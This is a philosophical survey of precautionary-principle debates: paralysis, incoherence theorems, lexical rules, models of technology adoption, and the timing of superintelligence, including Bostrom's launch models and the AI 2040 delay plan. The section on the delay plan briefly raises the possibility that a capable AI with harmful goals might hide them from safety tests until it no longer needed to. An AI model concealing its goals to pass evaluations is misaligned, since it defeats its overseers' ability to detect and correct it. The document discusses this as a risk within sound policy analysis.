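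The objection is weaker under other definitions of irreversibility. Pols and Romijn, for example, require that a harmful change destroy something the affected party has reason to consider irreplaceable. A power company that spends £10 million on filters can earn the money back, but nobody can replace an extinct bird. On this definition, the principle conflicts with itself only when a precaution also destroys something irreplaceable. A hydroelectric dam, for instance, might replace a coal plant but flood the only valley where a rare orchid grows. The delayed drug is another example, since a patient who dies waiting for it suffers an irreversible loss on any reasonable definition.

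### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson made a similar argument against what he called the catastrophe principle. As Turner and Hartzell explain it, the principle's harm condition is a catastrophe and its knowledge condition is "mere epistemic possibility", meaning only that nothing people know rules the catastrophe out.

Suppose a government bans a new pesticide because, for all anyone knows, it might wipe out the insects that most crops depend on. For all anyone knows, the ban might lead to a bad harvest, then a famine, then a nuclear war. The ban meets both conditions as well as the pesticide does, so the principle also calls for precaution against the ban.

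Manson compared this with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. But God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe to protect themselves. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a precaution, another bare possibility will always justify doing the opposite.

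This objection seems decisive against the catastrophe principle. Making the remedy milder wouldn't help, since even a small research grant might lead to disaster. But the objection doesn't refute principles that require some evidence of harm. There may be good evidence that a pesticide kills insects and none that banning it would start a war.

Turner and Hartzell accept that a stricter knowledge condition would avoid Manson's objection, though a very strict one would exclude the uncertain cases that precaution is meant for. But the less evidence a principle requires, the less people will know about which precautions would work, so a principle can avoid contradicting itself and still leave officials with no idea what to do. For example, if nobody knows how a pesticide harms bees, officials can't tell whether spraying it at night would help.

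The Wingspread statement covers harm to human health or the environment but doesn't say what to do when the two conflict. For example, genetically modified crops might feed hungry people but damage wild plants. One solution is to write separate principles for health and the environment and decide which takes priority, but this means ranking the harms, as a critic like Sunstein would want.

They also criticize the statement for setting no upper limit on precaution. A factory that has installed one filter could nearly always install another. Requiring precautions to be cost-effective would set a limit, but officials would then need to know roughly what each filter achieves. Supporters had turned to precaution partly because such information was missing.

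Turner and Hartzell conclude that they can't find a way to make the principle more precise without making it less plausible. They suspect that it is plausible only because it is vague. That is a broad conclusion to draw from revising one text, particularly one that covers any harm. Hartzell's later principle for catastrophes is much more precise.

### When the harms are unequal

Defenders often reply that action and inaction are seldom equally dangerous. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argued this during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*. Its example is a walker who sees a dark pool that may be quicksand. If the walker can go around the pool without meeting another deadly danger, going around is the sensible choice. Similarly, the Center argued that saving energy could make many offshore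 oil wells unnecessary at "no appreciable risk".

Somebody still has to compare the two sides to know that they are unequal. For the quicksand this takes a few seconds and requires no probabilities. In harder cases a rough comparison may be enough if the most pessimistic estimate for one option is better than the most optimistic estimate for the other. A rough comparison doesn't help with arsenic, where a lower legal limit might save from six to more than 100 lives and cause 4 to 29 deaths. The Center for Progressive Reform concedes that people must weigh the risks when both sides carry real ones, as when the alternative to offshore drilling is nuclear power.

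Sunstein had already considered this reply. He accepted that global warming might be far more dangerous than cutting emissions. But he thought a principle that applied for this reason would be a different principle, under which officials weigh all the risks and take particular care over unlikely catastrophes. This seems right, although the revised principle could still help someone who would otherwise ignore unlikely catastrophes.

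Another reply is that a precautionary principle can exclude minor risks. The Rio wording covers only serious or irreversible damage. (The Center describes it as covering "serious and irreversible" harm, which would be narrower.) Setting a minimum level of harm works well when the precaution is cheap and easy to reverse. The saccharin labels, for example, didn't threaten serious damage to anyone, so a principle limited to serious damage could recommend them without forbidding them.

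In the arsenic case, the result depends on where the minimum is set. If a principle covers only threats that might kill at least 50 people a year, it covers the old arsenic limit, which might kill over 100 in the worst case, but not the expense of the new limit, which might kill 29, so it favours the new limit. If the minimum is 20 deaths, it covers both and favours neither. Officials who choose the minimum with the arsenic dispute in mind have in effect already weighed the two harms. But if a legislature sets the figure years in advance, it makes a general judgment about which harms matter most, and companies can't reopen that judgment whenever a new rule would cost them money.

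In some disputes, the harms on both sides are serious enough to meet any minimum a legislature might reasonably set. A country that closes its nuclear power stations avoids the risk of a major accident but may burn coal instead, which kills people and warms the climate. Sunstein thinks a ban on the insecticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in at least some poor ones, where DDT may be the cheapest and most effective defence against malaria. Officials in those countries have to compare the harms or find another way to control mosquitoes.

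### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel's rule that a principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends is a direct answer to the paralysis objection.

Suppose officials follow a rule that they must prevent any loss of life for which there is a scientifically plausible mechanism. The rule supports the lower arsenic limit, but it also counts against that limit, because there is a plausible mechanism by which higher costs lead to deaths. The rule therefore fails Steel's test. Officials could instead require stronger evidence, such as studies linking a particular hazard to deaths in particular places. If there are such studies of arsenic but only a general correlation between income and health, the revised rule supports the lower limit without also counting against it.

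Officials could also change the remedy by giving small towns grants for water treatment, which would keep bills down so that fewer people switched to wells. The grants would still cost money, but they would remove one of the two ways the new limit might kill people.

Under this reply, officials must still investigate the dangers of a precaution as carefully as the danger it is meant to prevent, but they don't have to add up the deaths on each side or estimate probabilities. The reply is also more precise than the claim that harms are seldom equal.

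A principle with a knowledge condition gives no weight to a harm that falls just short of the required evidence, however large that harm might be. Suppose good clinical trials show that a drug kills ten patients a year, and there is a plausible but untested theory that withdrawing it would allow an epidemic that kills 10,000. If the principle covers any loss of life and requires only a plausible mechanism, it forbids both keeping the drug and withdrawing it. Requiring evidence from trials makes the principle consistent, but officials would then have to withdraw the drug and ignore the epidemic. They could avoid this by applying the principle only to threats of at least 1,000 deaths, but they would be choosing that number because they had already compared ten deaths with 10,000.

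If the harms are similar and the evidence is equally good on both sides, no such adjustment will help, because any version of the principle that supports the precaution will also forbid it. Under Steel's requirement, officials then can't use the principle to justify that precaution, and they have to find a different remedy or weigh the harms. The paralysis objection still applies to these cases, but it doesn't show that every precautionary principle forbids everything.

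### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Many people think that building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could lead to human extinction. A precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes would still seem to forbid it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that not building it would also be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that he thinks a superintelligence could learn to cure.

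Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any particular day, but will die within months without treatment. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk but offers many more years of life if it succeeds. Because refusing surgery is also dangerous, the patient has to compare the two options.

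His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

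(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33 percent, though that is still a risk most people would consider enormous.

Gardiner's conditions for maximin don't rule this gamble out, because people may care a great deal about living for centuries. A principle about irreversible harm doesn't settle the matter either, since death is irreversible whether AI or heart disease causes it.

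### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can wait while research makes a launch safer. In this model, people die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and the risk of failure falls at a yearly rate of *r*. Setting the derivative of his formula for life expectancy to zero shows that developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

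(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the formula favors launching once the risk falls to about 19 percent. Developers who started with a risk of 50 percent would wait about nine years, and those who started with 15 percent would launch immediately.

At 19 percent, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes during that year, and a launch would have had about a four in five chance of saving them. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is no longer a reason to wait. If research removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula's threshold for launching would be a risk of about 69 percent, because waiting would reduce the risk so slowly.

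The model's death rate seems too high for this purpose. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so that the average remaining life is 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the people now alive. At that rate, with research still removing a tenth of the risk each year, the formula gives about 6 percent instead of 19. The figure would rise as people now alive got older, but with realistic death rates the model's optimal wait would still be considerably longer.

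Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. In a further model, developers decide how long to pause as they go, launching early if the system keeps passing safety tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This resembles the reasoning behind option value, except that people die while developers wait for information.

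A badly designed pause could also make things worse. A ban on civilian research might push the work into secret or military projects. Enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during a pause, AI could advance more suddenly when the pause ended, giving people less time to react. Bostrom says these are among the reasons his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

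Steel's requirement offers one way to choose between a launch and a pause. If the harm condition is a very large number of deaths, a long pause may meet it as easily as a launch, provided that failing to prevent deaths from ageing counts as doing harm. If the harm condition is human extinction, deaths from ageing don't meet it, because new generations replace those who die. The principle can then support a pause, unless there is similar evidence that the pause could lead to extinction, for example by making later progress more sudden.

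### Future generations and consent

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are now alive and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction has a large effect on the results because it leaves out the descendants who could carry on if everyone now alive died of old age, but who would never exist if an AI killed everyone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the restriction surprising because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He expects Bostrom to reply to critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks this isn't good enough, because an author is responsible for choosing which view to study first. It is normal for philosophers to examine one view at a time, but policymakers who hear only that a 97 percent risk can be worth taking may not notice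 the restriction.

Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the recommended delay. In the example with an initial risk of 50 percent, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Häggström also objects that most people don't care only about how long and how well they live. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. One of Bostrom's models includes some aversion to such gambles, and its recommended delays are somewhat longer.

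His other complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. The surgery analogy seems to support him, because a surgeon can't operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would decide for everyone. It is less clear whose consent a delay would need. An 80-year-old with a fatal disease might want an early launch and never have agreed to wait.

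Commenters on an online forum where the paper appeared made related criticisms. One pointed to a footnote that lets readers interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that would die. On that interpretation, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everybody would consider that plan monstrous, but for anyone who cares about future generations, the 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have children.

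Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. Both points are reasonable, but they mean a higher life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

Other commenters thought the paper paid too little attention to ways of extending life that don't need superintelligence, such as conventional medical research. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could make a much longer delay worthwhile. He considers this more plausible if advanced AI is several decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

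### A delay until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this plan rather than predicting it, and calls it the "least bad plan we currently know of". Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios, in *First look*, that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence creates.

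Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would prevent AI systems from rapidly accelerating AI research, require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, and allow other companies and countries to catch up. They would also try to keep the arrangement reversible. If the agreement collapsed after several years of building data centres, companies could race ahead with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

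This addresses one of Bostrom's worries about a pause, but it would be hard to carry out. A government that no longer trusted its rival would have a strong reason to keep its new data centres, and destroying them would waste the money spent on them. The group thinks verification would at least be feasible, because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

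Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments follow the plan, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, he accepts that this is "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. A principle that prohibited any option with a plausible chance of catastrophe would prohibit this plan too, so the case for the plan depends on comparing risks.

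On some assumptions, Bostrom's model would favour such a delay. Suppose a launch ten years from now would carry a 15 percent risk of killing everyone. With the model's death rate, people would do better to wait if launching today carried a risk above about 33 percent. With 170,000 deaths a day, the threshold is about 21 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If that killed everyone, waiting would be better even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

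Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. He points out that a capable system with harmful goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on tests to reveal them. If so, the fast progress that Bostrom expects after developers build a capable system might not occur, or developers might mistake passed tests for progress.

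The harm done by waiting also depends on what people can do with AI in the meantime. In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is already better than top human experts, and the economy grows very fast. If AI at that level found treatments for common fatal diseases, fewer people would die during the delay and the case for an early launch would be weaker.

The group puts the chance that governments will adopt this plan or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. The comparison between a launch now and a launch in ten years assumes the delay happens. A failed attempt might leave the original risk in place and make the United States and China trust each other even less. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would depend less on an early agreement.

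The plan would also let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers didn't find a way to make superintelligence safe. Humanity as a whole can reverse a delay, since a later government can end it, but it can't reverse extinction. Still, Pols and Romijn's point that a change is always irreversible *for* somebody applies here, because a person who dies of cancer in 2035 can't benefit from a treatment that a superintelligence discovers in 2041.

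## Has the principle been proved incoherent?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argued that people who accept trade-offs between some risk of catastrophe and other benefits can't also use a precautionary principle to choose what to do. Anyone who weighs launching superintelligence against delaying it faces a trade-off of this kind, with benefits such as longer lives.

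Some writers call the principle "incoherent" when they mean the paralysis objection, as *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* does. Peterson instead meant that a precautionary rule conflicts with other rules of rational choice, but a rule can do this without contradicting itself. "Never eat meat" conflicts with "eat whatever your host serves", yet a vegetarian can follow the first by giving up the second.

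### Peterson's rule and his three conditions

Peterson considered people who can rank outcomes by how good and how likely they are, without knowing exact probabilities. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. He looked for a rule so weak that every supporter of precaution would have to accept it.

He proved two theorems, and the rule in the second and more general one tells people to prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome. It applies only if the fatal outcomes of the two acts are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is "sufficiently" more likely than the other. Peterson then added three conditions on people's preferences:

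- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people don't prefer the other.
- Complete ordering: people can compare any two acts, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.
- The Archimedean condition: if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

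The third condition is the disputed one, because it requires trade-offs between fatal and ordinary outcomes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates it with a gamble that has equal chances of winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Suppose losing 10 counts as fatal. Moving ten percentage points of probability from winning 10 to winning 5 lowers the average outcome by 0.5. Moving ten points from losing 10 to losing 5 raises it by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

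Peterson proved that nobody's preferences can satisfy the rule and all three conditions. He considered the conditions reasonable, so he rejected the rule.

Stefánsson later proved a stronger result, which shows more simply how the conflict arises. Suppose officials are comparing three designs for a chemical plant, with 1, 2 and 3 percent chances of a fatal explosion. They think a difference of one percentage point is too small to trigger the rule, but two points is enough. Each riskier design would produce more medicine than the one before it, and they judge that this at least makes up for the extra point of risk. The third design is then at least as good as the first, but the rule requires them to prefer the first.

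This result doesn't depend on dominance. It also avoids an objection from Steel, who pointed out that people without numerical probabilities can't say which increase in risk *exactly* offsets a benefit. Stefánsson requires only that some benefit at least offset some increase. But the contradiction arises only if officials are willing to make such trades repeatedly and the steps don't shrink so fast that they never add up to two points. Officials who accepted a 2 percent risk and refused to go any higher would avoid the contradiction by giving up the trade-off condition at that point.

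### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. He first objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes. Many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most under ignorance, when nobody can write a complete list. For example, people did not foresee that mad cow disease would lead to a fatal brain disease in humans.

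Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied to all three of Boyer-Kassem's objections. On this one, he said the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that outcomes can in principle be ranked, perhaps after people learn more. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, since some outcomes may remain impossible to compare however much people learn. The objection therefore limits the theorem, though Stefánsson says nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for cases where the outcomes are unknown.

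Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself described the idea behind precaution as avoiding some outcomes even if the potential benefit of risking them is "enormous". The condition implies that ordinary benefits can make up for some extra risk of those outcomes, so anyone who accepts this idea of precaution has already rejected the condition. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that all values share a common scale. It may be unfair, for example, to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

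Peterson conceded that the "key intuition" behind the condition is at odds with the precautionary principle. A person who never accepted the condition isn't incoherent for violating it. Boyer-Kassem concluded that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

This seems logically right, but rejecting every trade-off would rule out some widely supported choices. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research even though it may make a catastrophe more likely, because they expect benefits such as safer roads and more accurate medical diagnoses. He also argues that values without a common scale can still sometimes be compared. Suppose freedom and pleasure are each measured from 1 to 10. It may be impossible to rank a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom against one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and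 2 of freedom might be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

The remaining objection is that Peterson's rule is a poor version of precaution because it ranks acts only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a nuclear power station is leaking and its managers can send in a repair team to do one of two jobs. Suppose the first job has a 15 percent chance of killing the team, all from one cause. The second could kill the team in six ways, each with a 5 percent chance, for a total of 30 percent. Managers following the rule would compare 15 percent with 5 and choose the second job, although it is twice as likely to kill the team.

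If the managers treat the six causes as one, the rule picks the first job. Peterson replied that this description is better, and that traditional decision theory can also give different advice when people describe the same problem differently. Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson hadn't explained why this description was better, and that the fatal outcomes in other examples might differ too much to merge.

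Stefánsson gives a better answer by applying the rule only when each act has a single fatal outcome. A full precautionary principle would need to cover more complicated cases, but it should still give acceptable advice in the simple ones. If it implies Peterson's rule in those cases, the conflict with trade-offs remains.

### Stewart's two theorems

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) extends Peterson's results to cases that Boyer-Kassem thought they couldn't cover. Stewart drops the assumptions of dominance and complete ordering, and allows that people may be unable to say which of two events is more likely. His theorems concern which options are acceptable rather than which are better. For example, a council might find both a library and a swimming pool acceptable even if it can't rank them and doesn't consider them equally good.

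Suppose a town must choose between two flood defences that cost the same, and that either of the floods below would count as fatal:

| | Chance of a flood that kills 1,000 | Chance of a flood that kills 10,000 | Total chance of a fatal flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Plan B | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Plan A is the same as Plan B except that the probabilities of the two floods are swapped, making the worse flood less likely. Stewart's first theorem assumes that such a swap is an improvement, so only Plan A is acceptable. But the theorem's precautionary rule depends only on the total chance of a fatal outcome, so it permits both acts if their totals are equal. The proof in Stewart's appendix uses only this kind of swap, between two fatal outcomes called *p* and *q*.

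The contradiction depends on the rule's clause about equal likelihoods. Stewart acknowledges that defenders might drop it and choose between acts with equal totals some other way. But the rest of the rule would still lead to bad choices. If Plan A's chance of the smaller flood were 3.1 percent, its total would be 4.1 percent and the rule would require Plan B, even though Plan B would kill 310 people on average and Plan A only 131. Defenders therefore have good reason to apply the rule only where the fatal outcomes are about equally bad.

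Stewart's second theorem concerns a rule of that kind, with no clause about equal likelihoods. Under this rule, if two options each have one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely, then an option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe is unacceptable. Stewart combines the rule with a very weak trade-off condition, which requires at least one exception. For some pair of options with the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, choosing the sufficiently riskier option is acceptable.

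The rule allows no exceptions, so a single acceptable one is enough to refute it. Boyer-Kassem had already suggested that precaution and the Archimedean condition conflict directly. A supporter who never accepts such trade-offs will deny that there is an exception, but that is harder to defend than denying Peterson's original condition, because it must hold in every case.

Much depends on what "sufficiently" means. If officials judge it partly by the benefits, an increase in risk from 1 to 3 percent might be enough to reject a perfume factory but not a factory making the only vaccine for a deadly disease. The rule would then have no exceptions and still allow trade-offs. But officials would have to weigh the benefits before they knew whether the rule applied, and that is much of the work of a cost-benefit analysis.

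### When acceptable risks add up

A supporter of precaution could ignore differences in risk and instead set a limit on the chance of catastrophe. If two options have equally bad fatal outcomes, people would then prefer one within the limit to one above it. Stefánsson shows that this rule can satisfy transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) but has a different problem.

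Suppose the limit is 1 percent and a government is considering replacing two pesticides. Each old pesticide has a 0.3 percent chance of causing an ecological catastrophe. Each new one has a 0.7 percent chance but gives a much better harvest, and officials think the harvest is worth the extra risk. Each replacement is acceptable on its own. But if the risks are independent, the two old pesticides together have about a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two new ones have about a 1.4 percent chance. The rule therefore requires the government to keep the old pair.

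The officials have violated a principle that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this principle, anyone who judges one plan at least as good as another in every part should judge it at least as good overall. Stefánsson limits the principle to cases where the parts don't affect each other, since two harmless chemicals may be dangerous when mixed. In practice, a regulator with a fixed limit would have to consider every pesticide anyone might ever ask to sell, because it couldn't safely approve them one at a time.

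This is inconvenient but doesn't seem irrational. A family can find each of ten holidays worth its price and still be unable to afford all ten. Similarly, a government that wants to keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1 percent can reach that limit by accepting risks that each looked worthwhile. Stefánsson acknowledges that supporters of precaution might be able to accept this result.

Ignoring very small risks altogether is more troubling. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold below which people may ignore risks will either lead them to ignore things they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable by people with ordinary abilities and information. If a lottery kills one of ten million people, each person's risk is negligible, but someone is certain to die. This also matters for Peterson's rule, which excludes fatal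 outcomes that are "negligibly unlikely".

Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenged the scope of Stefánsson's results using judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions consistently. Groups sometimes have inconsistent preferences even when every member is consistent. If three regulators rank three pesticides A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee's preferences may therefore be cyclic whether or not it uses a precautionary rule. This is a reason to be careful about applying conditions such as transitivity to committees, but it doesn't help a single regulator who follows the rule and accepts trade-offs.

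### Putting catastrophe first

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches responded to the theorems in 2021 by openly giving up the trade-off condition. Their "lexical" rule ranks catastrophe above all other losses, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter before any other. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains how the rule works. Each outcome gets two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. People choose the option with the highest average first score, and so the lowest chance of catastrophe, and use the second score only to break ties.

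The rule satisfies all the standard conditions of expected utility theory except continuity, which would require trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary goods. It also gives officials a reason to prefer a smaller chance of catastrophe to a larger one, unlike the infinite loss that Taleb and colleagues assign to ruin.

In *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha extend the approach to cases with several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, people should minimise the expected number. If any one of them would make everything afterwards irrelevant, they should minimise the chance that any occurs. A government that faces dangers whichever way it decides can therefore compare them, which is how Bartha and DesRoches answer the charge of paralysis. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model to include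 ethical catastrophes. Their example is barring men who have sex with men from donating blood, which people may defend as a precaution against HIV but which may also amount to discrimination.

The main drawback of the lexical rule is that no ordinary benefit can justify even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe. If a cure for every form of cancer raised that chance by one in a trillion, the rule would forbid using the cure.

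Stefánsson raises a further problem with setting a threshold for catastrophe. Suppose a government decides early in a pandemic that 10,000 patients in intensive care would be catastrophic. Its health experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most 9,999, and ministers decide that the economic gain is worth it. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and forecasts 10,000. If ministers give this opinion any weight, no economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown, even though the forecast is only one patient above the other experts' maximum.

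Stefánsson argues that making the line vague doesn't solve this, because it leads to either circular choices or no permissible choice. For example, ministers might give health absolute priority only when one policy is clearly catastrophic and the other clearly isn't. They could then prefer a policy with 10,000 patients to one with 9,000 because it is better for the economy, and 11,000 to 10,000 for the same reason, but prefer 9,000 to 11,000 on health grounds. If they may choose a policy only when no other is preferred to it, they can't choose any of the three.

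A sharp line makes more sense for human extinction, since there is a real difference between everybody dying and almost everybody dying. Even then, the rule would give absolute priority to tiny differences in probability. Bartha and DesRoches defend it mainly as an accurate model of precautionary reasoning in actual cases. They also argue, on practical grounds, that when people know too little for a standard calculation, a simple rule may lead to better decisions even if it is only approximately right. Stefánsson accepts that it may. But people would still need to know which option has the lower chance of catastrophe, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about in a dispute like the one over superintelligence.

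### Putting trade-offs first

Stewart describes an alternative that reverses the order. People start with a range of probabilities they consider reasonable and keep only the options that have the best average result under at least one of them. They then choose cautiously from those options, picking the one whose lowest average result across the range is highest.

Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a wet year is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent, and can plant one of three crops:

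| | Tonnes in a wet year | Tonnes in a dry year | Lowest average in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Millet | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Beans | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rice has the highest average if the chance of a wet year is above about 56 percent, and millet if it is lower. Beans never have the highest average, so the first step eliminates them. The second step then picks millet. A farmer who used only the second step would plant beans, which would be better for a family that needs 5 tonnes to survive.

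Stewart presents this rule as a way to make precaution acceptable to people who already believe in expected utility. It limits precaution considerably, because precaution has a role only while the probabilities or the values of the outcomes are uncertain. If the farmer learned that the chance of a wet year was exactly 60 percent, the first step would leave only rice, even though rice would produce nothing in a dry year.

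### Which versions the theorems reach

The theorems are a problem for people, such as Steel, who use precaution to choose actions, prefer a sufficiently lower chance of catastrophe, and also accept some trade-offs. According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts that Peterson's rule follows from his own version of the principle, and treats the theorems as showing which parts of standard decision theory he has to reject. He still has to explain which trade-offs his principle permits.

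The proof of incoherence does not apply to the Rio wording, which restricts officials' reasons for delay without ranking their options. It also does not apply to rules about what to believe. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains that Peterson himself thinks the principle can survive as a rule of this kind, which would favour false positives over false negatives and consider the views of all experts. Such a rule may face other difficulties. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson argue that people should require less evidence of a threat to ten billion lives than of a threat to ten, but that they will often disagree about how serious a threat is, so somebody has to decide whose assessment counts.

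The incoherence proof also doesn't apply to the irreversible-harm principle, at least when regulators calculate the value of waiting as in the forest example. They use ordinary averages, so a large enough benefit can justify a higher chance of losing the forest, and they have no reason to follow Peterson's rule.

Maximin ignores likelihood, so it escapes for the opposite reason. If two options have the same worst possible outcome, maximin treats them as equally good, even if the chance of that outcome is 1 percent with one and 50 percent with the other. Peterson's rule would require people to prefer the first, so he was wrong to think that every supporter of precaution must accept his rule. But treating those two options as equally good violates the condition that the less likely a bad outcome is, the better, which is at least as hard to give up as any condition in the second theorem.

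## Should AI be held back until more is known, or deployed in order to learn?

Economists who study AI regulation mostly compare ordinary averages of costs and benefits, so the incoherence theorems don't apply to their work. They disagree about how people find out that a technology is harmful. In the forest example, the biologists would have made their findings whether or not anyone cut down the trees. Evidence about AI might likewise come without wide use, from laboratory tests or a few early incidents. But it might come only after many people have started using a system, in which case delaying deployment would also delay the evidence.

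### Waiting for bad news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, considered an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. Sectors using it will then want to switch back, but some can't. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

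Let *μ* be the chance that the technology is the harmful kind. If it is, a disaster arrives at an average rate of *λ* a year. Each year without one is a reason to worry less, and *μ* changes at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

If *μ* starts at 20 percent and *λ* is 0.05, *μ* falls by about 0.8 percentage points after one year without a disaster. After twenty such years it is about 8 percent.

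Suppose a sector would produce *O* this year with the old technology and *N* with the new one, and that after a disaster the new one would do damage *D* a year. The sector should adopt if

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, *μλ* is the yearly chance of a disaster, and *η* is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck permanently, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new one's damage exceeds its output. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* or *ρ* − *G* converts a yearly amount into a total for all future years, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

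If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. All of the caution in this model therefore comes from irreversibility, partly because the model includes no damage in a sector that switches back, as if people noticed the harm the moment it began. Asbestos does not fit this assumption, since workers exposed to it would still fall ill after their factory stopped using it.

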